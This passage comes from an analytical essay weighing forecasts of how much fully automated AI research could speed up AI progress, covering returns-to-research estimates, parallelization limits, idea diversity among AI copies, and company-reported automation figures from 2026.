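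His answer holds up in the formula, as long as the AI staff really are that fast. If the extra staff contributed nothing, AutomatedCorp's speedup would fall from 13 to 7 when ρ is 0, and from 4.2 to 3.5 when it is −0.4. But if the company had to run its AI staff at human speed, as 10 million ordinary workers, his power of 0.3 implies that effective labour would rise only about tenfold, and the speedup would be about 3 when ρ is 0. So most of the gain comes from thinking faster, and we can learn little about that from the past because human researchers have always worked at roughly the same speed.

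Thinking faster also makes the wait for experiments feel longer. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. To a researcher working at fifty times human speed, three months would feel like twelve and a half years. More chips could shorten the wait only if the calculation can be divided well among them, and each experiment has steps that can't start until earlier ones finish.

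Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual models wrongly assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even though they allow each doubling of researchers to help less than proportionally. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

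He proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up and recombining their work. He calls these means "parallelization technology", which includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that researchers were the scarcer of the two. If so, the effect of adding researchers in the past is a poor guide to what would happen when their number grows far faster than the ability to organise them.

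Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and results instantly and need no years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. Progress after that depends on how quickly coordination tools improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less quickly, or it may settle at a faster steady rate.

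He suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. Researchers could then see at what group size agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination changes that size. Until someone does this, crowding should lower the forecast more for larger workforces, but by an unknown amount.

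### A goal that people already know they can reach

Dynomight attributes much of GPT-2's delay to uncertainty about whether language models were worth paying for. AI companies today have far less doubt that larger models and better algorithms will justify their cost, and they have plenty of money to invest in both.

This speeds up human and automated researchers alike, so it barely changes their relative speed. It matters mainly for interpreting the past, because a forecast that attributes all thirteen years to a shortage of insight is too high.

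Knowing the goal could still help automated researchers more than people, because a very large workforce is most useful when it can split a well-defined problem into many parts, and a known goal makes this easier. But companies at the frontier are often trying to do something nobody has done before. In the experiment with forgotten algorithms, models that knew only the goal succeeded much less often than models that had a description of the method, so this advantage is probably modest.

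### Copies with the same blind spots

Human researchers in a field have different training, tastes and obsessions, while AutomatedCorp might have 200,000 copies of one model. Greenblatt recognises that AI researchers could each be as good as any person and still do worse as a group, because they are too alike to find the best ideas. His comparison assumes the company has already solved this problem.

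*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study in which the ideas that language models generated clustered in narrow regions, and suggests that adding more agents may not be enough to spread them out. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas might each count as new compared with the published literature and still be variations on a handful of templates. A company that scored its ideas one at a time would miss this repetition.

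Suppose a model cannot think of a fifth of the ideas a field needs. Adding copies of it would never fill this gap. A second model with unrelated blind spots would reduce the missing share to 4%, but models that learn from much the same text probably share many blind spots. If human researchers had to supply the missing fifth at their usual pace, and each idea built on the one before, a twentyfold speedup on the rest would make the field only about four times as fast.

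Developers may be able to fix much of this. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose measuring how much a model's ideas crowd together compared with those of unaided people, and find that changing how the model generates ideas can reduce the crowding. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a simulated research community in which both the diversity of the agents and the structure of their discussions seemed to matter, though the community's novelty score was only slightly higher than a single-agent system's (5.24 against 4.94).

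Trammell calls the present lack of variety among AIs a severe limitation, and says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers eventually to make teams of AI researchers more varied than human ones, because a neural network is far easier to reshape than a brain.

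## The forecasts and the record of AI-assisted research so far

To forecast how fast an automated company would progress, we need to know how much AI software improves for a given amount of research. Forecasters usually estimate this by comparing how fast software improved in some field with how fast the field's research effort grew. This gives the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

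This method doesn't require anyone to judge how late an idea was. But it still attributes the improvement to research effort, so if much of the improvement came from bigger computers, it has the same weakness as the argument from early invention.

### Why a value above 1 matters

Eth and Davidson explain returns to research with a toy model. A company has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the company can therefore run two AI researchers on the same chips.

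Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and if difficulty keeps rising at that rate, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together take eight months, by which point the toy company has doubled its efficiency infinitely many times.

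In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. The slowing company in the example has an *r* of about 0.6, and the accelerating one about 1.7.

Progress can still be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and so on.

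No real company can double its efficiency infinitely often. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can become infinite only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, which is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Each cycle may include training a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson think a company could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model.

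### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson collect estimates of *r* that Epoch AI made for five fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much experience a program needs) | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers. They then adjust for two things the estimate leaves out. Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and developers also improve models after the main training run. Each could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, so they put its current value at roughly 1 to 4.

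Holding hardware fixed lowers *r* again, because past researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments. The best guess for *r* at a company with no new chips is 0.5 to 2. The adjustments are large enough to move *r* from one side of 1 to the other, so the measurements alone can't settle whether progress would accelerate.

Eth and Davidson suggest investigating whether growth in hardware made past advances such as the transformer possible. Gundlach and colleagues have since found that the transformer's advantage grows with training compute, which is a reason to favour the lower part of the range.

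### Sixty per cent and twenty per cent

In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this analysis into a forecast for Forethought. They imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and buys no more chips. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress in four months at about 40% and 10%.

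A "year of progress" here includes the gains from both software and computing power at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so six years of software progress on fixed hardware count as three years of AI progress. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would count as five years on this scale.

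The simulation's three main inputs are the initial speedup, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The estimate of returns starts with history and is then adjusted five times.

| Step | *r* after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Historical estimate |
| Better software also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
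| Improvements after the main training run | 4 | Judgment |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Judgment |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 | Two historical rates of progress in image recognition |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits |

The final figure is close to the original estimate only because large upward and downward adjustments almost cancel out. Forethought allows for *r* to be three times higher or lower than 1.2.

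Forethought's estimate of the initial speedup is based mostly on judgment. A survey about having 30 fast copies of each colleague gave averages of 5 and 14, which Forethought doubles to 10 and 28 because the answers covered AI progress as a whole. Other interviews, about how much a researcher would slow down with a tenth of the compute, lead to an estimate of 21, and a simple formula gives 15. Forethought deliberately sets its median, 8, below all four estimates.

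The distance to the limits on software is largely a judgment as well.

The initial speedup alone almost reproduces Forethought's two main results. Fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as usual for a year, and fitting ten years into one requires it to improve twenty times as fast. Forethought treats each doubling of the initial speedup between 2 and 32 as equally likely. If that speedup stayed constant for a year, the chances of fitting three and ten years of progress into one would be 60% and 17%. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%, because cases in which progress accelerates roughly balance those in which it slows down.

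Although the forecast uses a historical estimate of *r*, its most quoted results could have come almost unchanged from a survey of what researchers expect. The estimate matters more for the extreme results, because no initial speedup in the range is large enough to fit ten years of progress into four months without further acceleration.

Forethought also simulated a company that spends some of its software gains on faster training, and the results hardly changed. The simulation sets ρ, the substitution parameter for labour and compute, to 0, so fixed compute never caps research output. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

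### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a different method. According to Forethought, the 2025 version relies less on returns to research and more on an estimate of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. The forecasters then shorten that time based on how much they expect AI to speed up the work.

Most of these inputs are judgments too, including the forecasters' own guesses and their survey of eight friends. Small changes in method also change the results a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland's combined estimate for a company staffed by AI researchers was 26, but Forethought cites 417 from an analysis of specific improvements in the same project. Forethought roughly estimates a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than in the *AI 2027* forecasters' median scenario.

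The clearest historical input to the forecasts is the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. This trend tracks what AI can do and provides little evidence about how quickly a larger workforce finds ideas.

The project updated its forecast again after METR reported on research inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the move towards earlier dates but, unlike the project, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These forecasts are about when full automation will arrive, and someone could accept an early date but still expect only a small speedup afterwards.

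### Cutting the returns by two thirds

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill challenged the estimates of *r*. When they measured research effort by counting papers, their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1. But a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language modellers took from image recognition.

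They therefore made another estimate for language models, using the growth of OpenAI's computing power and staff after 2022. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, because it made up about two thirds of research spending. With growth rates in natural logarithms, where 1.1 means roughly a threefold increase a year, the calculation is:

r = software growth ÷ (⅔ × compute growth + ⅓ × staff growth)

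r = 1.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return when a company adds both chips and people. If it adds only AI researchers, it increases only the part of the input that has a weight of one third. Assuming ρ is 0, Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which brings them all below 1. The estimate for OpenAI falls to about 0.3.

Forethought adjusts for the same problem but lowers *r* by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it used Ho and Whitfill's cut instead, *r* would fall from 4 to about 1.3, and the remaining two adjustments would lower it to about 0.5. With that value and Forethought's other median assumptions, the first year after full automation would bring about two and a half years of software progress, compared with eight if the initial pace lasted.

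The initial speedup would also be smaller. Forethought's simple formula gives a speedup of 15 when labour accounts for half of the research input, but only about 6 when it accounts for a third.

The disagreement is mostly about which experiments matter. Forethought defends its small cut with Davidson's argument that researchers made progress in the past even though they couldn't run more near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill count all computing power, which grew enormously. If they are right, much of the past progress depended on growth in computing power, which a company with fixed hardware wouldn't have.

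They don't consider their estimate reliable either. It leaves out academics, whose numbers and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so the true *r* may be higher. They also doubt the formula. Economists designed it for whole economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further calculations of this kind, and they propose three:

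- Train models with old and new data and old and new algorithms, to find out how much software progress comes from data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful innovations they find.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

They admit that a test at the largest scale would need a training run that only a few companies can afford. Researchers have since done smaller versions of some of this work, such as Patel's comparison of data and model design. But in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the experiment with random budgets among the evidence they wanted.

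### What AI systems were doing by late 2026

According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic said that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March. OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

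Both companies are measuring themselves, and Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings. The share of research work done by AI may also be a poor guide to its share of the progress. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, points out that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take only a few hours. An AI system could do many of these without coming up with any of the ideas.

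People also still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's September 2026 article *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

In an independent test in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two projects are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the result fits what researchers told Owen about the importance of choosing ideas and directions.

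There is some evidence that AI systems are getting better at those choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

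Estimates of AI's effect on people's productivity vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff estimated about 4 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean better AI.

### Whether AI progress has sped up

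If automated research is already having a large effect, AI progress should be accelerating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace.

A smaller acceleration of progress may have begun in late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

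This claim is only about the extra progress. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast as before and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.4 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's system card. Noahpinion warns that METR relied on unpublished data, so outsiders must take much of the report on trust.

The size of the acceleration also depends on how one measures it. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd notes that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's version, but on Anthropic's it seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic includes more coding and other practical tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the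 top scores in Epoch AI's version.

He pays more attention to Anthropic's index because coding skills matter more for automating research. But a company can also improve quickly at whatever it chooses to work on. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, when researchers notice that current methods can do well on a new test, they put all their effort into it and the scores rise very fast. Interconnects considers this a normal technological process, not a sign that intelligence is taking off.

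In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, Ramez Naam reads the companies' figures more sceptically. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and he sees no sign yet that overall progress has accelerated. He expects diminishing returns to make each further speedup harder and more expensive. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

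According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress now costs more. If so, higher spending could explain part of the speedup. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. Progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if:

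returns to research × extra research per point of capability × points gained from better software > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research both seem to have tripled each year. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. So each new point has to make research about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

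To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI made little difference to engineers' productivity at that time and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. That is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

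They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Even 9% may be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making engineers faster doesn't speed up every part of research. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, the figure would be only 2 to 4%, and the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

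But different assumptions could easily reverse the conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, engineers became about 19% more productive with each of those points. The assumed rate of software progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement a year, but if it were tenfold, as Ho guesses, the returns to research would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough.

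In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also listed reasons it might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Why partial automation is a weak test

Both optimists and sceptics can explain the record so far, because automating part of a job has a limited effect on its overall speed. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

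| Share of the work AI does instantly | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

This is a simplification, since AI systems also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, but it shows why the largest effects should come when research is almost fully automated. Greenblatt expects full automation to make progress about 20 times as fast. Someone who expects only a threefold speedup could make almost the same prediction as Greenblatt for a company that has automated a quarter of its research.

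Forethought simulated this approach to full automation too. In that version, AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first, and the effect grows steadily over five years. With a final speedup of 8, software would improve about 2.5 times as fast as usual after one year. If software accounts for half of AI progress, progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast. So even a forecast that ends with an eightfold speedup doesn't imply a doubling of overall progress in the first year. (The simulation starts from the AI of 2025, and Forethought chose five years because it expects that computing power for AI development could keep growing rapidly for about that long.)

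The companies also kept adding chips throughout this period, so their experience may show whether AI labour helps when computing power is growing, which bears on step 4 of the inference from history. Step 5 is about a workforce that grows a hundredfold or more on fixed hardware, which no company has tried.

A measured speedup also doesn't show whether progress will go on accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which more productive research makes progress faster, but progress becomes self-amplifying only if the feedback grows faster than the difficulty of further research. In the same model, companies that share their improvements can produce self-amplifying progress across the industry even if none could do so alone, so evidence from a single company could be misleading.

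Early in 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. It described OpenAI's plan to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" in about nine months. In September, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built such an intern, though people still set its research priorities. This supports the forecasts of how soon AI would take on research tasks, but not any particular speedup factor.

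Forecasts of the speedup mostly concern later years. In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective training compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. A modest acceleration in 2026 is consistent with both forecasts. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

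Clark reports a shorter-term prediction by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thought AI might reasonably be able to do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. The best model he listed could do tasks of about 12 hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to check her prediction.
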